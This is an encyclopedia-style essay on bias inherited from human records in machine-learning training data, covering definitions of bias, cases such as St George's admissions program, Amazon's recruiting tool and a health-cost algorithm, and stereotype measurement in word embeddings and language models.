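# Bias Inherited from Human Records in Training Data, and Whether It Should Be Removed

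## What bias means, and how research came to treat it as a fault

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Many of the examples are ordinary human records, such as court files, hospital bills, exam results, hiring decisions, news articles and photo captions. People made these records in societies with prejudices and unequal chances, and a program that learns from them can pick up both. Researchers call the result algorithmic bias, and since the 2010s a large field has worked on measuring and reducing it. Most researchers in the field assume that the bias is a defect. Some philosophers and computer scientists disagree, and the disagreement comes partly from the word "bias" itself.

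Universities increasingly use programs to predict which students will succeed, and *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) uses such a program as its running example. The university's training data are the files of past students. Each file includes a recorded answer, called the label, such as the student's average first-year grade. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that connect the rest of the file with the label. The result is the model, in effect a formula that takes a new applicant's file and returns a probability of success. The grade is a proxy for success, which nobody has measured directly, and the university could have chosen a different proxy, such as salary after graduation or the respect of fellow students.

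Now suppose that racism within the university has held some of its students back. Minority students in the files will have succeeded less often than others who resemble them in every other respect, and the model will give new minority applicants a lower probability of success. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 majority students in the files did well, compared with 65 of every 100 comparable minority students. The model predicts 80% and 65%. These predictions match the record exactly, but they are off by 15 points when judged by the principle that a student's chances should not depend on race. An admissions office that acts on them will turn people away because of how the university treated earlier minority students. A developer who raised the lower figure to 80% would close the racial gap but introduce an error of 15 points against the record.

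The numbers also depend on the choice of label. If minority students face extra difficulties mainly in their first year, a model that learns from first-year grades will rate them lower than one that learns from second-year grades. How the model is used matters as much as the numbers, since the same code that keeps people out when used for admissions could get them extra help when used for tutoring.

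### Four senses of the word

In statistics, bias is a property of an estimation method. If the method produces an estimate θ̂ of some true quantity θ, its bias is E[θ̂] − θ, where E[θ̂] is the average of the estimates over all the samples one might have drawn. A method is therefore biased if its estimates are too high or too low on average over repeated sampling, not because one unlucky sample gives a wrong answer. The Statistics.com glossary entry *word of the week bias* gives the textbook example of variance, which measures how widely values spread around their average. Dividing the sum of the squared distances of n sampled values from their average by n gives an estimate that is too small on average; dividing by n − 1 corrects this. The uncorrected formula is biased in this sense without being unfair to anyone. Whether a method is biased also depends on which quantity one chooses as θ.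 The student model's predictions can be statistically unbiased as estimates of grades but biased as estimates of ability, if grades understate some students' ability.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead a learning method to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. For example, two curves may pass through the same past grades but predict different grades for an applicant unlike anyone in the files. A method that prefers the smoother curve has an inductive bias towards smoothness, which need not involve any group of people.

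Psychologists use "bias" for habits of thinking such as confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes these cognitive biases from learned prejudice, which people may hold without knowing it and even while sincerely opposing it. Cognitive biases matter for training data because people who have them write the records. An examiner who expects weak work from a student, for example, is more likely to find it. But Abeba Birhane warns in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that human minds and algorithms differ enough that tests of human bias, such as the implicit association test, can mislead researchers who apply them uncritically to software.

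Social bias follows group lines such as race, sex, age or dialect. It can enter the data through prejudiced judgments, but also through accurate records of unequal lives. Researchers usually call it historical bias when it comes from past inequality or prejudice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as occurring when a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic although "in principle it should not". Statistics alone cannot identify historical bias in this sense, because someone must first decide what ought to depend on what, and no dataset contains that information. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticizes statistical definitions for leaving out discrimination and its social causes. Its example is the algorithm of the Austrian public employment service, where "gender bias" refers to more than a statistical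 error because the software amplified discrimination that women already faced.

Even careful researchers confuse these senses. Statistics.com notes that some people call data biased when it misrepresents the population, while others call it biased when its groups are unequal in size. The two meanings can conflict. *Bias by Design* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) examines data from Spanish clinical studies and lists as "age bias" the fact that most participants in a Parkinson's study were between 60 and 79, but adds that this matches the known pattern of the disease. Evening out the ages would therefore make the sample less representative of patients. The fault, if there is one, is that a model may learn to recognise old age instead of Parkinson's.

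### From a slanting line to an unfair system

English took the word from the French *biais*, "oblique", in the early 1500s. Grammarphobia's *Our slant on 'bias'* (2017), which relies on the Oxford English Dictionary, traces the first printed use to a French grammar of 1530. By 1570 bowls players were using it for the shape that makes a ball run in a curve, and for the curving itself. The moral sense appeared a year later, when George Buchanan applied the word to the character of Mary, Queen of Scots. Statisticians adopted it much later. The University of St Andrews' *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (B)* cites "biased errors" in an 1897 paper by A. L. Bowley and "biased sample" in G. U. Yule's 1911 textbook.

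In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) argue that "bias" in its strictest sense means only a slant and carries no judgment, and they suggest that bias became a bad thing in statistics with Ronald Fisher's work. The dates fit this account poorly, since Bowley was already separating biased from unbiased errors in the 1890s, and the sense of prejudice is some three centuries older than the statistical one. The neutral sense did come before the sense of prejudice, but only by about forty years, and the origin of a word does not settle what researchers should mean by it now.

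Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum introduced an influential definition of bias in computing in 1996. They called a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes a repeated mistake unless its outcome is unfair, as when a program denies someone a good on unreasonable grounds. It also excludes one-off unfair treatment that happens by chance.

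Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by its origin. Preexisting bias, such as the racism that lowered the grades in the student files, comes from social institutions and practices. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, for example when a ranking program breaks ties alphabetically and applicants named Zhang lose every time. Emergent bias appears only in use, for instance when a university adopts a model that worked well enough at another university with quite different students.

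Fazelpour and Danks start from a wider definition, on which algorithmic bias, in its most neutral sense, is systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact from some norm or standard. The norm may be statistical, moral, social or legal, and a model can meet one while it violates another, as the 65% prediction does. People who use this definition can call a pattern a bias and still have to argue about whether it is bad. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition makes "a fair bias" a contradiction, so anyone who shows that a pattern is a bias has also shown that it is unfair.

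Under the wider definition, almost anything can be called biased, because almost anything deviates from some standard. Listeners therefore learn very little from hearing that a model is biased until the speaker names the standard. Fazelpour and Danks would probably agree, since they ask for the standard to be made explicit. They reject another argument for leaving software out of the discussion, which is that an algorithm is mere mathematics and can no more be biased than a hammer can. They point out that developers optimise a model for some measure of success, and in choosing that measure they already rank some kinds of performance above others.

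Later researchers mostly followed Friedman and Nissenbaum in treating bias as a fault by definition. Birhane's encyclopedia entry defines algorithmic bias as performance or outcomes that are prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate, without separating inaccuracy from injustice. Public scandals help to explain this usage, because people who read about them learned the word as the name of a wrong. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, concluded that software widely used in the United States to predict reoffending was biased against racial minorities. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face analysis performed unequally by gender and skin tone, and the press reported that a recruitment program at Amazon had penalised women. Arias-Duart and her colleagues collected four definitions from general and medical AI research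 and judged that such definitions imply undesirable outcomes. Yet in their recommendations they quote other researchers who say that bias can also be desirable, and they point out that information about a patient's sex may improve predictions of heart disease.

### How common the negative assumption is

Ghosh and Wilson tried to measure how the field uses the word "bias". They searched about ten years of papers from four venues: the publications of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the FAccT conference on fairness, and the general AI conferences NeurIPS and AAAI. Keyword searches left 727 papers, and two rounds of screening by hand cut these to 189. Of these, 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias. Sixty-one of the 155 offered examples instead, such as a translation program that wrongly gives the doctor a masculine form when translating a sentence about a doctor, a nurse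 and a "she". The other 94 treated bias purely as a score on some metric. A 2020 review by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had found similar vagueness in language research, and Ghosh and Wilson see little sign that the field changed in response. Their figures on this point are shaky, because the abstract puts 94 of the 155 papers in the last five years and the introduction puts 74 of 136.

Measuring bias still requires a standard. One paper in the sample measures gender bias in image search by the normalised difference between the numbers of men and women in the results. If the difference is divided by the total, eight women and two men would score 0.6, and only an even split would score zero, so the standard is equal numbers. A search for "nurse" that returned men and women in the same proportions as the nursing workforce would count as biased. Anyone who thought the workforce was the right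 comparison would have to reject the metric, however precise it was.

Thirty-two papers explicitly described bias as negative. Ghosh and Wilson infer the same attitude in the rest because 163 of the 189 papers offer a new debiasing method or benchmark, and people seldom build tools to remove something they think is harmless. This inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than an explicit statement. The way they selected papers is a larger limitation. They kept papers about human identity or slanted content, such as political bias, and excluded work on effects such as position bias or recency bias, so a paper that used the word neutrally had little chance of being included. Their 82% figure therefore describes research on social bias, not AI research in general. They also checked only the first 250 of more than 3,000 search results for each of NeurIPS and AAAI, and missed papers that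 don't use the usual keywords.

They argue that bias is not always harmful, using a hypothetical model that decides who gets a flu vaccination first. It puts older adults ahead of younger ones and children ahead of adolescents. One could call this age bias, but older adults and young children run a higher risk from flu, and a model that ignored age would treat them unfairly. The example shows that unequal treatment by group can be right. It does not refute Friedman and Nissenbaum, who would deny that the model is biased, since nothing about it is unfair. That disagreement is about the meaning of a word. The substantive questions are what reason makes the vaccine model acceptable, and whether any such reason applies to the student model, which also reflects a real difference between groups.

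A much larger survey gives a more mixed picture. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) collected 6,520 articles published since 2000 that mention bias. They ran a topic model on the abstracts, which groups words that tend to occur in the same texts. After they dropped unstable and irrelevant groups, 18 topics remained, and coders read the leading papers in each to determine what bias meant. In research on fairness it meant discrimination, and in medicine it meant an error to remove before a system reaches patients. In other fields, researchers add bias on purpose. Some search algorithms find better answers sooner by taking a biased random walk, which steps more often towards promising solutions. Programs that predict where people will look in a picture do better with a built-in "center bias", because people tend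 to look at the centre.

Jarrahi and colleagues conclude that some communities see bias as a tunable parameter and not as a problem, and they quote an argument from 1995 that a program could not generalise at all without bias. Their conclusion holds for the search and vision research but is less convincing where the topics share only the word. In a neural network, each unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds a constant b called the "bias", and passes on f(w·x + b). Statistics.com traces that usage to electronics, and engineers who tune b are not expressing a view about prejudice. Another of the 18 topics concerns the "bias field", a smooth distortion in magnetic resonance images. The method cannot detect these differences in meaning by itself, because it groups words by the other words they appear with. Even the human coders agreed on only 75% of the topics when they judged whether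 a topic had to do with bias. Still, the survey can show how many different things researchers in neighbouring fields mean by the term, which a reading of 189 papers on social bias cannot.

Neither count could show whether researchers are right to object to social bias. For the student model, that depends partly on why the figure is lower for minority students. Grades may measure them badly, examiners may have marked them down, or the data may accurately record how the university reduced their chances. It also depends on what, if anything, makes the difference bad once its source is known.

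## How institutional records carry past decisions into data

A row in a dataset results from many small choices. A registrar designs a form, a clerk fills it in for the people who come to the counter, a manager scores each employee once a year, and long afterwards a developer picks one column to predict. Few of these people mean to disadvantage anyone. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) explained to lawyers how discrimination can still result from the way developers define the outcome, label the examples, collect the data and select the facts a model may use. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, sorted such problems by the stage at which they arise. Three of their seven categories concern the data itself: representation bias, measurement bias and historical bias.

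### From a person to a row of data

Records cover only the people whom someone or some device noticed. Boston collected pothole reports through Street Bump, an app that detects potholes with a smartphone's sensors. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use this example in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness to show that even data about roads depends on people. Fewer residents owned smartphones in poorer areas and in areas with many elderly people, so potholes there were less likely to appear in the city's data.

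Representation bias, in Suresh and Guttag's scheme, occurs when a sample under-represents part of the population and the model then works badly for that part. This can happen even when the sample is drawn correctly. If 5% of the adults in a medical dataset are pregnant, the model has few pregnant patients to learn from. Other samples come from the wrong place, or only from people an institution had already selected, such as patients who seemed ill enough for further screening. About 45% of ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled pictures came from the United States and 2.1% from India. Models trained on ImageNet were worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan.

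The form then limits which facts about a person are recorded. In 2017 the *New York Times* found that Black and Hispanic students' shares of enrollment at more than 100 American colleges had fallen further behind their shares of the college-age population between 1980 and 2015. But the colleges' figures had included a "multiracial" category only since 2008. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that some students who would once have ticked "Black" may have ticked the new box instead, which the comparison did not account for.

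Someone must also decide which recorded outcome will stand for the goal. A bank wants to know who is creditworthy, but as Barocas and Selbst observed, lenders created that concept to decide whom to lend to. It is not a property people have in the way they have a height. Suresh and Guttag call it measurement bias when the recorded proxy poorly reflects the construct, the unobserved quality that matters, or is produced differently in different groups. First-year grades, the label in the student model, can be such a proxy. A factory that inspects one site more strictly will count more errors there, even if the workers are equally careful everywhere. Hospitals use a diagnosis to stand for having a condition, although doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups.

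An error in the label does more damage than an error elsewhere in the file, because the model learns to reproduce the label. Let Y be the quality that matters and Y′ the recorded label, and suppose the record understates Y by an amount d for members of one group, so that Y′ = Y − d. If the other facts x in the file reveal who belongs to the group, the best prediction of the label for a member is E[Y′ | x] = E[Y | x] − d. More records of the same kind would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be too low by d.

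Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model that misses heart attacks in women, and it improves when she adds records of more women who had them. The other builds a model that rates job applicants from their résumés, using human assessors' scores as the label. It rates women low, and adding more women to the data doesn't change that. More data helped the first model because it had too few examples of women, but it didn't help the second because the same assessors had scored the added women.

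Human judgments are often used as labels. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan looked at the 30 competitions with the largest prizes on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the best model, and found that 14 involved making decisions about individuals. In one of these, entrants had to build programs that match the marks human graders give to essays. Experiments have shown that graders sometimes give lower marks to work they associate with a particular group.

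A sample that represented Boston 30 years ago no longer represents the city, and a model that learns from it may be wrong about the people who live there now. Historical bias is a separate problem. It arises even when the data is current and perfectly sampled and measured, so better collection cannot remove it. Suresh and Guttag suggest that developers might deliberately over-sample or under-sample some people, which would make the data less like the world.

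### Wrong data and unjust facts

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) separates two ways injustice gets into data. Accuracy-affecting injustice makes the data wrong. If managers prejudiced against women give them lower marks than men who work equally well, their records understate how good the women are. Nonaccuracy-affecting injustice produces facts that the data records correctly. If politicians unjustly give less money to schools in poor neighbourhoods, some children will leave school with weaker skills, and a fair test will record the weakness.

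One can often tell the two apart by asking what better measurement would do. Honest reviews would shrink the gap between the women and the men, whereas a better test would confirm the gap between the pupils. Hellman thinks critics who call data biased usually mean only the first kind. She expects that kind to become less common as data collection improves, leaving the second. She argues that people can have moral reasons not to act on data of the second kind, even though it is accurate.

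Hellman's distinction only partly overlaps with Suresh and Guttag's categories. Their measurement bias can come from an honest mistake, which she treats as ordinary error. Their historical bias covers any accurate data that leads to harm, whether or not injustice caused the conditions it describes.

Accuracy, like statistical bias, depends on what the data is supposed to measure. Hellman classifies arrest data as inaccurate where policing is unjust, even if police count every arrest correctly, because researchers use the data to measure crime.

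### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s St George's, in London, rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on their written applications alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, thought a computer could do this work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose candidates, then wrote a program to imitate them, partly to make the process more consistent. In 1979 the program and the panel both graded the applicants, and their grades matched 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

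The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988, *A blot on the profession*, *British Medical Journal*). In late 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, passed an office where an administrator was entering applications. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (2020), Collier recalls asking him to enter one candidate twice. Higher scores were worse. The candidate scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference fits the official inquiry, which, according to IEEE Spectrum, found a penalty of up to 15 points for a non-European name and 3 on average for being a woman.

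The administrator had objected in 1984, and his line manager had told him to keep it confidential. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. Each year, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *St. George's medical school*, 1988).

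Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program had introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias of the staff. Franglen's method makes this likely, but the match between program and panel does not prove it. If the program and panel agreed on 90% to 95% of the 2,000 applicants, they disagreed on 100 to 200. That is more than the 60 who may have suffered, so the program could have been harsher or milder than the panel towards women and minorities. The panel left no list of penalties to inspect. St George's admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. Other schools may have discriminated as much or more without leaving such clear evidence.

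Under Hellman's distinction, this data is inaccurate. Franglen fitted the program to the panel's choices, which understated the suitability of women and minority applicants because the penalties applied regardless of academic merit. As a remedy, the commission recommended collecting more data through a question about race on the national form, because without one nobody could compare the students a school accepted with those who had applied.

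### Amazon's recruiting tool

Franglen wrote his rules by hand, but about thirty years later Amazon's engineers left the rules to machine learning. From 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh built software to score job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people familiar with it. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, mostly by men.

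By 2015 Amazon had noticed that its models treated men and women differently for software and other technical jobs. The models gave little weight to common skills, such as the ability to write particular programming languages, and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the models neutral to these terms but had no guarantee that they would not use other signs of an applicant's sex. It disbanded the team by early 2017.

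In Dastin's account, Amazon's recruiting tool hardly worked at all, though people often describe it as effective but sexist. It often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random by the time Amazon abandoned it. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

The case is also harder to classify than St George's, because Dastin does not report which outcome the models learned to predict. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman assumes that the tool looked for résumés like those in its training data, which would all but guarantee that it reproduced the existing workforce. If so, the résumés accurately recorded who had applied, and any injustice that kept women out of engineering had shaped the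 applicant pool itself. The mistake was to treat similarity to past applicants as a measure of quality. But if the models learned from which applicants Amazon had hired, the word "women's" would lower a score only if past candidates who used it had been hired less often than similar candidates who didn't. Recruiters who passed over good women would then have made the data inaccurate, as the panel did at St George's. Either way, the scores were poor evidence of talent, since nothing in Dastin's report suggests that captains of women's chess clubs were worse engineers.

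### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Such software scores roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the inputs, label and scores of one widely used product for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large hospital between 2013 and 2015.

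The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

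The score was fair to both groups as a prediction of costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and to the way doctors perceive Black patients. Because of this gap in spending, a model that predicted costs accurately had to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

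To estimate the effect, they simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation relied on knowing how ill the patients turned out to be, which a working model has to predict. In a second experiment, they trained three models in the same way on different labels and compared the 3% of patients whom each ranked highest.

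| Label the model learned | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share but weakened the prediction of costs. This increase in the Black share is smaller than the simulated one but is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. Doctors, who made the final decisions for most patients, corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that followed the scores without regard to race.

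The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new label did not require changing the learning method or including patients' race in the model's inputs.

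The claims data accurately recorded spending, including any effect of injustice in keeping spending on Black patients low. But the hospitals used it to measure need, and it was an inaccurate measure of need, just as a correct count of arrests can be an inaccurate measure of crime. So the data, as the hospitals used it, falls on the inaccurate side of Hellman's distinction. A better label, such as illness, removes only the inaccuracy. Black patients in the study had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, and White patients had 1.2. If unjust conditions caused part of that difference, a model trained on illness will still reproduce it, although in this case that directs more help to the people who were wronged.

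Researchers have since tried to make such errors easier to catch. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the same choice of label between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The method identified the least biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. A developer would still have to think of the alternatives, since the method can only compare the labels it is given.

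By November 2026, a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had also moved away from clinical tools that use race as an input, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy research organisation KFF. That reform would not have helped in the Obermeyer case, where the software never used race. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) judges that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. He advises hospital leaders to check products for equity before buying them and to demand transparency from vendors. He adds that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

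## How human writing, images and judgments carry stereotypes into language models

The makers of the hospital software had to choose a label, and they chose medical costs. Nobody has to choose a label for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous collection of text (its corpus) and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text.

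Suppose the words "the nurse said that" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed by "she" 90 times and by "he" 10 times. Each time, training penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" a probability of 1 − q, its average penalty is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9. The model learns to link nurses with women because it would predict the text less well with any other value of q. Training also gives similar internal representations to words that appear in similar contexts, so the link extends to sentences that are not in the corpus. The 90% need not match the share of women among nurses, since writers do not mention people in proportion to their numbers.

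### The Word Embedding Association Test

Researchers first measured such links in word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a fixed list of numbers called a vector. Words that people use in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used these cosines to build the Word Embedding Association Test. They modelled it on the implicit association test, in which psychologists time how fast people sort words into categories. People tend to be faster when two categories they associate, such as flowers and pleasant things, share a response key. For the embedding version, take a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B.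 The word's association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B.

A positive score means that w lies closer to A. To compare two sets of target words, X and Y, one divides the gap between their average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together.

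Suppose A is a set of career words, B is a set of family words, and the targets are two male and two female names. If John's vector has an average cosine of 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, John's score is the difference, 0.10. Suppose Paul scores 0.02, Amy 0 and Lisa −0.08. The men average 0.06 and the women −0.04, a gap of 0.10. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.064, gives a d of about 1.56. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, researchers reshuffle the names between the two sets. Four names can be split into a first and a second pair in six ways, and one of the six gives a gap this large, so the result could easily be luck. Caliskan and her colleagues used eight names on each side, which can be split in 12,870 ways.

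They applied the test to ready-made vectors for 2.2 million different tokens, computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. The table compares three of their results with those from earlier experiments on people.

| Association | People tested | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 38,797 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with the arts | 28,108 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
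| Male terms with science, female terms with the arts | 83 | 1.47 | 1.24 |

In the vectors, flower names were also closer to pleasant words than insect names were, and European American names were closer than African American names were. Other associations reflected real differences. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and words for women correlated at 0.90 with the share of its workers who were women in 2015.

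The two columns of effect sizes agree in direction, but their magnitudes are not comparable. The human figures measure differences between people and the embedding figures measure differences between words, so 1.81 does not mean that the web is more prejudiced than the 38,797 volunteers. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that other researchers have since proved that the test systematically overestimates bias. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that people also write down prejudices they hold openly, so the test measures explicit and implicit bias together.

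In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) studied how stereotypes changed, using word vectors computed from American texts and Google Books for each decade from 1910 to 1990. For each occupation, they measured how much closer its vector was to words for women than to words for men. In every decade, this measure correlated with the share of women in the occupation according to the census. Occupations were on average closer to words for men, but this gap shrank from the 1950s on as women entered these jobs. The adjectives closest to women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in 1990. These associations changed most sharply in the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement.

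Garg and colleagues also asked whether text reflects who does a job or what people believe about it. They compared word vectors from Google News with census figures and with online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. Separately, the census figures accounted for 41% of the variation in the vectors and the ratings for 66%. When both went into one regression, only the ratings remained significant. The raters may not have been typical Americans, but the result suggests that text reflects stereotypes more closely than it reflects employment.

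Both studies examined an older kind of word embedding, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Current language models compute a new representation from the whole context, so researchers now mostly examine the text these models produce or the probabilities they assign.

### Which texts and whose judgments

A corpus can contain only what somebody wrote down, kept and digitised. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, point out that traditional archives held mainly the papers of governments and elites, and began to record other people's lives in earnest only with the social history of the 1960s. Some gaps are deliberate, as when Gestapo officers burned their files at the end of the Second World War. In the United Arab Emirates, a stigma against women photographing their faces leaves too few such photographs for a representative sample. The internet over-represents young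 people and people in developed countries.

Researchers tend to use whatever online material is convenient. Jo and Gebru counted, from titles alone, at least 21 papers at one language technology conference in 2019 that dealt with Twitter, other social media or online news. They argue that professional editing does not solve the problem. The *Wall Street Journal* for years supplied the standard dataset for teaching programs to recognise parts of speech. It has its own topics and politics, and its editors choose articles to please readers, without considering what a program might learn from them.

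Copyright also affects which texts are convenient to train on. In *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, the legal scholar Levendowski (2018) argues that copyright pushes developers towards sources that are easy to get and legally safe, even when those sources are demonstrably biased. For example, in 2026 anyone in the United States may copy a book published there in 1930 or earlier, the period when "placid" and "delicate" were most closely associated with women. Levendowski proposes relying on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. This would let developers choose from more recent and more varied works, though they could still choose biased ones. Her argument fits small, cautious projects better than today's largest models, whose developers have copied web pages in bulk.

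Developers then discard most of what they have copied. A quality filter, usually a small program, scores each document by how closely it resembles writing someone considers good, and the developers keep only the top scorers, sometimes as few as 10%. Other filters remove hate speech. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which software misclassified African American English as hate speech or treated it as incorrect. A filter built on such software could delete ordinary posts by speakers of the dialect and keep other people's descriptions of those speakers.

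After pretraining, people's judgments shape the model more directly. Annotators write example answers or choose the better of two, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they wrote or preferred. This can correct only what the annotators see. Hofmann and colleagues observe that common collections of such ratings contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and standard English alike. When annotators label pictures of people, the right category depends on the purpose. Jo and Gebru explain that a person's own description may be right in general, but a researcher who wants to document discrimination may need to know how others perceive that person.

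Jo and Gebru call mass scraping "laissez-faire" collection and contrast it with the "interventionist" practice of archivists. An archive starts with a mission statement defining whose records it will collect before it looks for material. The Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe, for example, exists to document women's lives. Full-time curators appraise what comes in, more than one person reviews their decisions, and the archive records what it has added or rejected. Some archives seek out communities whose papers nobody has kept, or let those communities decide how to present themselves.

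Not all of this can work for a language model, because nobody can appraise each document. One person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 6,000 years to read the web text that Caliskan and her colleagues used. Writing a mission statement and recording what the filters removed would take much less work, and would at least let outsiders see which choices shaped a corpus. Jo and Gebru do not claim that more intervention is always better. Even a complete and careful archive of records from 1910 would describe women as people did then.

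### Dialect, age and gender in large models

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether language models react to dialect by adapting an experiment from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", with the opening translated as "I am so happy". They put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy". The texts never mentioned race. A second set of tweets, whose meanings were not matched across the two dialects, gave broadly the same results. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4.

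The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. Of the five adjectives that the older models linked most strongly with the dialect, three ("ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid") were also among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models' agreement with the human answers was strongest for 1933 and fell with each later study, almost to chance by 2012. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, most of the models gave more favourable adjectives than people had in any of the studies.

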